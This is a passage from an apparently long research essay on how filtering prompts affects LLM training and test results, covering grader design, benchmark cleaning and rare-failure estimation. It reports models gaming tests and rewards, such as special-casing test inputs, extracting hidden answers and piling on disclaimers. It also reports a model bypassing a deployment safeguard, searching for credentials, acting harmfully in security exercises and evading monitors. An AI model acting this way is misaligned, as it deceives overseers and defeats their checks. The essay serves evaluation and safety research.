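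They applied this to 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, and it removed 244. For comparison, they separately deleted 244 of the 1,000 at random. They then trained models on each version and measured how much more often each model chose the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions. The figures are increases in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Model | No filter | Forecast-based filter | Random deletion |
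|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

The forecast-based filter did better than random deletion on two models but worse on GPT-4.1, and a second selection by the forecaster produced the same ranking. Most of the differences are tiny. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, Chen and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of their filter from that of no filter.

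The filter helped more when there was more to remove. With 10% of the data replaced by flattering business advice, it reduced the added misalignment by 26% on one model and 59% on another. It was much worse at finding subtle faults. In a separate test with known bad examples, even with the forecasts, a classifier caught only 21% of the deliberately weak coding responses.

The study supports removing examples that contain bad responses, especially obviously bad ones. It involved no impossible tasks and no reinforcement learning. Its models learned to imitate fixed responses, so a bad response could only teach them the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn honesty or cheating from the same impossible task, depending on how the grader scores its attempts.

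### Whether the grader can reward an honest failure

Infeasible tasks may be useful when the grader can reward an honest failure and harmful when it can't, which would reconcile these results. The arithmetic of GRPO supports something close to this. Suppose a coding task has tests that contradict its instructions. In seven of eight attempts, the model reports the contradiction. In the eighth, it writes code that recognizes the test inputs and returns whatever the tests expect. The table gives the advantages under four graders.

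| Grader | Reward for honest report | Reward for cheating | Advantage of each honest report | Advantage of the cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the tests | 0 | 1 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| Gives cheating no credit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalizes cheating | 0 | −1 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| Rewards the honest report | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Training with the first grader makes cheating more likely and honest reports less likely, while training with the last does the reverse on the same task and responses. A grader that only penalizes cheating has the same effect here as one that rewards honesty, because the honest report only needs to score higher than the cheating attempt.

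This may help explain how penalties for cheating on other tasks taught Astra to leave the planted targets alone. But if the model fails the tests and falsely says it has finished, a grader that looks only for cheating will score that claim the same as an honest report. OpenAI addressed this case in GPT-5's training by rewarding the model for admitting failure.

Shi and colleagues' results fit this account, since their rule gave an honest "I don't know" the highest reward available. So do Anthropic's, because an environment that a model can't solve without cheating is one where honesty earns nothing. But several results show that a suitable grader isn't enough:

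- The model has to give the honest response at least occasionally. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly ever did, and a 10% share of unanswerable questions taught it almost nothing.
- The model may learn to imitate honesty. In February 2026, Anthropic discovered that a model in training was gaming a reward for honesty by piling on disclaimers, and it undid three days of training partly for this reason.
- Other instructions can compete with honesty. GPT-5.2 invented far more answers about missing images when the prompt demanded a strict format.

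Grading also requires knowing which tasks are infeasible. Shi and colleagues had made their tasks infeasible themselves, and OpenAI had disabled the tools, so both knew. When a model always fails an ordinary prompt, the developer usually doesn't know whether the task is infeasible or just difficult. Rewarding "I don't know" on all such prompts would teach the model to give up on difficult ones.

None of these studies tested the explanation directly. To do so, researchers would train copies of one model on the same impossible tasks with different graders, train another copy without those tasks, and compare how often each copy bluffs or cheats on new tasks. Shi and colleagues came closest, but they varied the share of unanswerable questions and kept the reward rule fixed.

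### What a pass-rate filter would keep

A filter based on pass rate can't distinguish a useful impossible task from a harmful one, and it may well keep the harmful one. Under the common rule described earlier, for example, the model attempts each prompt 16 times, and the filter keeps prompts with a pass rate between 20% and 80%.

Suppose the grader checks only whether the tests pass, and the model cheats on an impossible task 38% of the time, the average rate Khursheed and colleagues measured after training. Because cheating counts as passing, the task looks moderately difficult. The filter would keep it about 91% of the time, and training would then reward the cheating.

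Suppose the grader rewards an honest "I don't know" on unanswerable questions, and the model gives that response 2% of the time, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did after training on answerable problems. These questions would look almost impossibly hard, and the filter would keep each one about once in 4,000 times. The model would hardly ever train on the questions that could teach it to stop guessing.

These figures are only illustrations, because real rates vary from task to task. But the 38% cheating rate of a small model that researchers had trained to cheat is similar to one reported for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic system card, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when a prompt told it not to. These rates were lower than those of all Anthropic's earlier models.

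The usual reason for dropping prompts that a model always fails is that many of them are broken. But that rule keeps impossible tasks on which the model has found a way to cheat. Finding these tasks requires a person or another model to read the attempts. Anthropic's automated monitors do this, but the company found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long.

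### Impossible tasks in testing

An impossible task that is unsuitable for training can still be a good test. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real. It added such a test afterward. In a simulated version, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behavior outside a simulation, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated.

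Anthropic now asks the outside organizations that run its security evaluations to confirm beforehand that every exercise can be solved, because models tend to look for forbidden routes when one can't. This is a sensible precaution against accidents, but solvable exercises won't show what a model does when there is no solution. Anthropic therefore also needs the deliberately unsolvable tests it has added.

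## How missing cases distort test results

Developers learn how a filter has affected a model mainly by testing the model. If the tests lack the kinds of prompts that the filter removed from training, the model can get worse at those prompts while every reported score goes up.

### How a training filter becomes a blind spot

The simplest way for a test to end up with no hard or contested prompts is for the developer to filter them out of a pool before setting aside part of it as the test. This would be an easy mistake to make, since it seems natural to clean a dataset before splitting it.

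A developer can also keep the test separate but use it to choose the filter's cutoff, as Gao and colleagues did with AlpacaEval2 for Selective DPO. This favors cutoffs that suit the kinds of prompt in that test. Finally, even if the test includes every kind of prompt, the developer may report only the average, which gives little weight to small groups. In image classification, reporting worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, guards against this.

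Suppose 88% of the prompts a model meets in use are ordinary and 12% are contested. The developer has a written policy for the contested ones, so a grader can mark each response right or wrong. A model trained on all the prompts has an accuracy of 0.90 on ordinary prompts and 0.50 on contested ones. The developer then filters the contested prompts out of training, and the new model scores 0.93 and 0.35. The averages over all prompts are

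before: 0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.852

after: 0.88 × 0.93 + 0.12 × 0.35 = 0.860

| Test | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts only | 0.900 | 0.930 |
| All prompts | 0.852 | 0.860 |
| Contested prompts only | 0.500 | 0.350 |

A test drawn from the filtered pool shows a clear improvement, and the average across all prompts shows a small one. The drop in performance appears only in the results for the contested subset.

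The filter may still have been worth using. Over 10,000 prompts, the new model makes 264 fewer mistakes on ordinary prompts and 180 more on contested ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, that is a net gain. But if a mistake on a contested prompt is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the filter has made the model worse overall. The developer can't judge this without knowing how the number of mistakes changed on each type of prompt.

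With contested prompts at 12% of the total, their accuracy could fall from 0.50 to as low as 0.28 without lowering the full average. If they made up only 5%, their accuracy could fall to zero and the average would still rise.

Tuning on ordinary prompts can also lead a developer to choose the wrong filter. Suppose a milder filter gives an accuracy of 0.92 on ordinary prompts and 0.48 on hard or contested ones. A developer who tests only ordinary prompts will prefer the stricter filter, which scores 0.93 on them. But the milder filter has the higher average accuracy across all prompts, 0.867 to 0.860.

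A test needs enough contested prompts to distinguish a real drop in accuracy from chance. A test of 1,000 prompts would include about 120 contested ones, and the number of right answers on those would fall from about 60 to 42, which is unlikely to be chance. A test of 200 would include only 24, and a fall from 12 to 8 could easily be chance.

### Leaving out attempts in which the model cheated

Dropping attempts from a test can distort the result as much as dropping prompts. In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

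GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
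| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged the model's capabilities partly from the long-term trend and from other test scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

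A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so there may be no correct way to count it. Publishing all three estimates at least shows readers how much the result depends on the counting method. A developer who quietly drops tasks with unreliable rewards makes a similar choice without letting anyone else see the alternatives.

### What a test with no failures can show

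Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent tests. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate p is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million uses.

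The rule assumes that the tests are independent, but attacks on a model often aren't. In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. To test them, OpenAI had an attacking model write malicious emails and refine each one using feedback from earlier attempts. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the rule would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.11%. But they came from 100 chains, each built around one email. If attempts in a chain tend to fail together, the evidence is closer to 100 independent tests, which would put the limit near 3%.

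The rule also assumes that the grader recognizes every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

The most important assumption for filtering is that the test includes the same mix of prompts as real use. Suppose a filter has removed 12% of prompts from the test, and the model doesn't fail in 10,000 tests on the rest. The upper limit on its failure rate for the remaining prompts is then 0.03%. But the model could fail on every missing prompt, so its overall failure rate could be about 12%. Running a million more tests on the remaining prompts would hardly lower that 12% limit.

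An outside evaluation that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice of prompts can affect test results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated security exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

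A tester who removed the first version as underspecified would have measured a failure rate of 0.4% instead of 12%. In only 100 runs of the clearer version, the tester would have had about a two in three chance of seeing no failures. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so neither rate reliably predicts failures in real systems. But the difference between the rates is a strong reason to keep vague instructions in a safety test.

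### Counting rare failures in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also ran a much larger test, in which Astra continued 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's own staff, much as in Williams and colleagues' simulation. Another model simulated Astra's tools, and a monitor rated any misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behavior and would strongly object to it. In one case rated 3, Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception to a safeguard that permitted production deployments only from the main branch of the code.

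Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. A smaller test would have been much less informative. With 1,000 tasks, there would have been about a 53% chance of seeing no such flags for Astra.

The overall improvement hid at least one change for the worse. Flags at severity 1 or 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, but flags for searching for credentials became more common.

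Neither model received a severity-4 flag, which would mean the behavior was part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such flags is below about 1 in 18,000 on tasks like these. The behavior itself could be more common, because the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less informative to monitors than Sol's. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to.

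OpenAI also notes that staff use differs from public use, so it treats the results mainly as evidence about risk inside OpenAI. It lists evaluation awareness as another limit, since Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, so the awareness probably doesn't explain the improvement.

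The comparison between the models is more reliable than the absolute rates. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's own system card gave its severity-3 rate as 0.251%, nearly twice the figure in the Astra card. The two cards used different samples of tasks.

A drop in the number of flags can also be hard to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR warned that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible problems, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra has fewer visible problems than Sol, and its reasoning is harder to monitor. This makes a low flag count weaker evidence of good behavior, though it doesn't show that Astra is hiding anything. Astra also behaved better than Sol in several of OpenAI's other tests.

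### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The 3/n rule uses only whether each test ended in failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring the probability that the model will fail on it, called the elicitation probability. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% usually looks safe in a single test, but it suggests that somewhat worse prompts may exist.

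Their method starts from the most dangerous prompts in a test and estimates how much more dangerous the worst prompt would be in a larger set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, they assume that

−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

and estimate C and k from the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. In other words, each time n grows tenfold, −ln Q shrinks by the same factor.

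In this invented example, the factor is two thirds. A test of 1,000 prompts is large enough to measure the first two rows, and the formula gives the rest.

| Prompt | −ln Q | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% (forecast) |

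Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples and compared those forecasts with the results for much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

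The forecasts were less accurate across all the sample sizes tested. Forecasts of the worst query's elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. For a safety team, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

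Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and checked them for a telltale keyword. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The combined risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

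The method assumes that the test and real use draw on the same mix of queries, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the mixes differ. A filter that removed dangerous prompts from the test would violate this assumption where it matters most, because the forecast depends on the ten most dangerous prompts. Suppose a filter removed the most dangerous 1% of prompts in the invented example. Every remaining prompt would have an elicitation probability below 0.1%, and the method would forecast well under 1% for the worst prompt in 100,000, when the true figure is about 13%. RIP could have this effect if a developer drew test prompts from its output, since it evaluates each prompt by the worst of 64 responses.

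### Removing flawed test questions

Some questions should be removed from tests, because a flawed question can make a model look worse or better than it is. SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, gives a model a real problem from a public software project and runs automated tests on its solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 of these tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them found a serious flaw. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest for the new version, SWE-bench Verified.

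GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2% after OpenAI removed two thirds of the tasks. To check whether it had just made the test easier, OpenAI compared scores on tasks of similar difficulty, using reviewers' estimates of how long each task would take an experienced programmer. If the cleaning had only removed hard tasks, those scores would have stayed the same. They rose, most clearly in the two easiest groups, as one would expect if many of the removed tasks had been impossible.

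The new version also has a smaller share of long tasks, so part of the rise came from an easier mix. This is still a good check, and developers could use it on prompt filters too. OpenAI published the reviewers' ratings of all the tasks, so other researchers can examine the ones it removed.

Removing vague tasks probably lost little here. The automated tests accept only working code, so they couldn't have rewarded a model for asking what a vague description meant. A developer would need a different test to find out whether a model asks or guesses.

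Even this careful review missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of SWE-bench Verified even if the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit are all sound. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated the share at 5% to 10%.

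GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, an early sign that the model had seen information about the solutions during training. OpenAI would have missed this sign if it had deleted those tasks.

The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit that looked for both problems in SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI had recommended. It estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem human reviewers chose most often was that the tests check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass.

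OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high.

Coding tests aren't the only ones with errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very difficult academic questions, cites an analysis by the research organization FutureHouse that found about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. There is therefore a strong case for cleaning tests, provided that people examine the questions to decide which to remove. Removing questions just because models fail them would also remove evidence of real weaknesses.

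### A test built from failures

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did the reverse and kept only questions that models had answered wrongly. The questions are simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Five models tried each question four times, and at least one attempt had to be wrong. Kelly and colleagues then wrote variations on each question, which also had to make a model fail.

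This produced 315 groups of related questions. The researchers removed 64 groups because fewer than three of four people solved the original question, then another 115 after an audit found ambiguity, wrong answers or other flaws. The final test has 136 groups of four questions.

These numbers support both sides of the argument about filtering. The audit rejected 46% of the groups that had passed the human check, so many of the questions that models fail are defective. But the other 136 groups were sound, and a rule that discarded every question with a failure would have removed all of them. Cleaning also left three of the original 23 categories, including calculations with dates and times, with no groups. Kelly and colleagues report this loss, so anyone using the test knows that it doesn't cover those skills.

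They ran 18 models on the final test and sampled six responses to each question. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. For a stricter measure, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four responses to each of the four questions in a group would all be right. If a model gets c of the six responses to a question right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

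C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four responses from c. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the group. Suppose a model is right every time on three questions and five times out of six on the fourth. Its ordinary accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%, but its score for the group is only 33%. On this measure, the five best models averaged 86%.

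Part of that drop comes from random variation between responses, but the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed mostly in a repeatable way. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and had a 97.5% chance of getting all four tries at the same question right, so its pass rate on a few questions must have been close to zero. Most people can answer those questions, and reviewers had checked them for flaws, but a pass-rate filter would discard them as too hard or broken. The test would then miss failures that are easy to find when the questions are included.

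Models from different companies also tended to fail the same questions, which makes such weaknesses hard to spot by comparing models. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation, while the other three variations caused few errors.

Kelly and colleagues counted a response as a failure if the model refused, ran out of space or hit a technical error. They also recalculated the scores with all such responses counted as correct. This raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points and no model's by more than 5, and only three pairs of neighboring models changed places in the ranking. Unlike METR's result, this one depends little on how the researchers treated such cases.

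A test built from failures can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, because a much larger share of its cases are difficult. This test also has little bearing on contested prompts, since every question has an agreed answer, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

Tests built from older models' failures can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI tested Astra on prompts that attacking models had written to get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores don't represent their behavior in real use, because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

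## Ways to keep uncertain prompts in view

A developer can filter out prompts and still keep track of them. The easiest safeguard is to save the discarded prompts and test the finished model on them. Other methods keep the prompts in training but change who grades the responses, which responses count, or when the model sees each prompt.

### Auditing the discard set

The developer keeps a record of every prompt a filter removes, including the responses, the model that wrote them, the measurements and the rule that removed the prompt. After training, the developer samples the removed prompts and compares the finished model's responses with those of the starting model and, if possible, a model trained without the filter.

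The RIP filter discarded 15,462 of 20,000 prompts, including all of the roughly 2,454 that GPT-4 had declined as unsafe. Those prompts make up 15.9% of the discarded prompts, so a random audit sample of 100 would contain about 16 of them, and 19 out of 20 such samples would contain between 9 and 23.

This calculation assumes that the paper's safety figures and its 4,538-prompt training set are based on the same cutoffs. Yu and colleagues don't state the cutoffs for the safety figures, but the assumption hardly matters because the length rule and the reward rule each removed nearly all the unsafe prompts on their own. Almost any combination that includes one of them gives the same answer.

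The number of low-quality prompts in the discard set is less certain. One version of the paper counts a prompt as low-quality only if both GPT-4 and a large Llama model rated it poor. By that count, low-quality prompts fell from 22.9% to 8.9%, rather than from 31.59% to zero. On these figures, about 27 of the 100 sampled prompts would be low-quality, and at least 57 would be neither low-quality nor unsafe.

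Sixteen unsafe prompts are enough to show that the filter removes them, but too few to measure how the model handles them. Even if the finished model responded well to all 16, its failure rate on such prompts could be as high as 17%. With a log, the developer can select 300 unsafe prompts directly, and good responses to all of them would lower that upper limit to 1%. Random sampling is still useful for finding problems nobody thought to label, but a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the discard set.

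Sampling 64 responses to 300 prompts from each of three models would take little extra computing. RIP already required 1.28 million responses, 64 for each prompt, and this would add 57,600, or 4.5%. Grading the new responses would take more effort than generating them.

A log also has to cover exclusions made before the main filter. Yu and colleagues had already excluded non-English prompts and around 70,000 requests about the image generator Midjourney, and none of these appear among the 15,462.

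Later projects can also inherit a filter's gaps. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes training on WildChat conversations after excluding non-English prompts and users with fewer than three conversations. It then reuses RIP's minimum response length of 1,878, with rewards from a different reward model. That threshold came from one 8-billion-parameter model's responses to one set of prompts. A developer who copies it without a record of what it removed has no reason to suspect that it filters out requests for short replies.

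Yu and colleagues also filtered prompts for their 70B model using the 8B model's responses. The 70B model then scored 64.5 on AlpacaEval2, compared with 54.3 without a filter and 67.7 with a filter based on its own responses. Reusing a small model's filter saves compute, but it may discard some prompts that only the small model handled badly.

### Sending uncertain rewards to a stronger judge

If the problem is an unreliable reward, the developer can get a better one. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, did this while keeping every prompt in training. They trained a small reward model to compare two responses and estimate how unfamiliar the comparison was. When the unfamiliarity exceeded a cutoff, a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, reasoned about the two responses and gave a verdict.

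The measure of unfamiliarity is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

where φ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and its two responses, Σ reflects how thinly the training data covers comparisons like this one, and λ is a fixed scale. A comparison much like the training data has a u close to 1. The researchers tried cutoffs between 1.2 and 1.45.

The method was tested on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons in which style differences make the better response harder to recognize. The table compares sending the judge the most unfamiliar pairs with sending it the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

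| Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, unfamiliar pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, unfamiliar pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 seconds |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 seconds |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 seconds |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 seconds |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 seconds |

At 10.7%, sending unfamiliar pairs raised accuracy 1.8 times as much as sending random pairs. This gain is useful, but it also means many of the reward model's errors were on pairs that looked familiar.

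The benefit for safety was much smaller. On the safety pairs in another test, RewardBench, the small reward model was right 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 91.1%. When 42.5% of all pairs went to the judge, choosing them at random gave better safety accuracy (91.6%) than choosing them by unfamiliarity (90.0%). On RM-Bench's safety pairs, choosing by unfamiliarity did better, 92.7% to 91.6%. The differences are small, but a safety team couldn't rely on unfamiliarity to find the reward model's worst mistakes.

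Xu and colleagues then used the method to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 20,000 prompts. Sending 18.3% of comparisons to the judge raised the Arena-Hard score from 28.1 to 29.8, while sending a similar number chosen at random raised it to 28.5. They didn't compare this with dropping the uncertain prompts, so we can't tell from their results which approach gives better benchmark scores.

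The method is designed to ignore disagreement among people, since a stronger judge can't settle a matter of taste. If the judge rates two responses as equal, the difference in reward is zero, and that comparison doesn't push the model toward either. This is reasonable for two good versions of a speech, but it handles a borderline safety request poorly, because the developer needs a policy for such requests.

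The judge can also be a person. Active learning means choosing which examples to label by how much the labels would improve a model. Common choices are examples on which a model is least confident or several models disagree. The AERO method described earlier sends prompts for labelling when reward models disagree strongly on them. Xu and colleagues suggest sending their most uncertain cases to people and adding the labels to the reward model's training data, but they didn't try it. Without training on those labels, the reward model would remain just as unreliable on similar prompts.

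### Dropping responses and keeping the prompt

Sometimes only a few of a prompt's responses have unreliable rewards. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had a model write ten solutions to each of 164 programming problems and compared each solution's reward with whether its code worked. The rewards were most reliable when they were very high or very low. For training, the researchers therefore sampled several responses to each prompt and used mainly those with the highest and lowest rewards.

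To choose among selection rules, the researchers grouped responses with similar rewards, averaged each group, and measured how well a straight line predicted actual scores from rewards. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.886 with every response, 0.952 with only the best and worst, and 0.454 with only the best. Part of this pattern is a product of the measure itself, because R² tends to rise when the middle of a range is missing and fall when only one end remains. The training results are better evidence. The method raised scores by 7.9 points on HumanEval and 10.0 points on a harder set of contest problems, but by only 0.7 on MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks.

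RIP's experiments include a similar comparison. Keeping every prompt but avoiding the very worst responses didn't improve the AlpacaEval2 score, but it raised Arena-Hard from 37.9 to 40.7 and WildBench from 41.5 to 44.5. Those increases are 54% and 73% of the gains from RIP, respectively. The Arena-Hard scores are uncertain by about two points each, so the 54% is very rough. Still, on two of the three tests, avoiding the worst responses may give much of the apparent benefit of deleting prompts.

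A gentler option is to keep every response but reduce uncertain rewards. Hahami and colleagues derive a rule for this:

adjusted reward = μ − σ² / (2β)

Here μ is the average reward from several reward models, σ² is their variance, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If β is 1, a response with an average of 6 and a variance of 4 drops to 4, while one with an average of 5.5 and a variance of 1 drops to 5, so training now favors the second.

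If every response to a prompt is equally uncertain, the rule subtracts the same amount from each and leaves their order unchanged. Bukharin and colleagues warn that penalizing disagreement may also add noise to training, because they found almost no relation between disagreement and quality on ordinary responses.

None of these methods helps when all the responses to a prompt are bad. Such prompts need a response from another source, and they should appear at the top of the log.

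### Filtering now and checking again later

According to *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), developers who remove prompts that are too easy or too hard usually do so once, before training. The paper proposes filtering throughout training instead, so a removed prompt can return when the model has changed.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *VCRL*, combine this with replay, the reuse of earlier prompts. At each step they draw 128 mathematics prompts and sample 16 rollouts for each. If k of the 16 are correct, the prompt's score is

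4k(16 − k) / 16²

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the rollouts pass or all fail. After the first 20 steps, a prompt needs a score of at least 0.8, which means between 5 and 11 correct rollouts. Prompts outside that range leave the batch, and prompts from a memory bank take their places.

The memory bank holds only prompts that recently met the cutoff, and the software can replay each one up to twice. Dropped prompts go back to the dataset, where the software may draw them again.

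This worked well for mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.4 on five tests, compared with 41.8 for GRPO and 40.6 for DAPO. But training ran for 500 steps of 128 prompts from a set of about 17,000, so each prompt was drawn only about four times. If the model solves a prompt half the time, the prompt has a 92% chance of meeting the cutoff at each draw. That chance falls to 1.7% at a steady pass rate of 10%, and to about one in 2.5 million if the model fails the prompt once in a hundred attempts. In practice, this cutoff therefore excludes prompts with rare failures for the whole run, even though the filtering is meant to be temporary.

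A developer interested in oversight could reserve a few places in each batch for the dropped prompts and record the results, even when they are useless for training. Three places in each batch of 128 would allow 1,500 checks over 500 steps. Generating rollouts takes up much of the training time, but a developer could spare 2.3% of them for this. The checks would also show whether the model had become worse at prompts it once solved.

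### Minimum shares for each kind of prompt

A quota keeps a set share of one kind of prompt in the training set, whatever those prompts score. A developer would need to add back about 635 of the 2,454 unsafe prompts to restore them to their original 12.27% of RIP's training set. The responses to those prompts would also need suitable grades, since adding unanswerable questions taught models to admit ignorance because the grader rewarded it. With RIP's original rewards, some of the restored prompts might teach the model to comply with unsafe requests.

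Quotas depend on how the developer defines the kinds of prompts. Yu and colleagues compared RIP with several methods, including one that tags each prompt by topic and limits how many prompts each tag can contribute. With about 10,000 prompts, this method lowered the AlpacaEval2 score from 48.4 to 40.1 but raised Arena-Hard from 37.9 to 40.4 and WildBench from 41.5 to 43.4. The version they chose counted only tags that appeared more than six times in WildChat, so a rule meant to preserve variety did not protect the rarest topics, such as "market failure".

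Filters designed for safety need the same check. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that seem harmless but make a model less safe. An example's gradient is the change it would make to the model. The researchers compared the gradients of 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public training set, with those of known unsafe responses, and removed the 20% of examples that were most similar.

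The filter made models safer against an attack that appends an optimized string of text to harmful requests. The attack's success rate on a small Qwen model was 37.0% after filtering, compared with 47.7% after training on the full set and 52.0% after removing a random 20% of it. Two other small models also improved, and scores on general ability changed little.

But the removals were far from even:

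| Part of Tulu 3 | Share removed |
|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (safety prompts) | 41.0% |
| WildJailbreak (safety prompts) | 39.4% |
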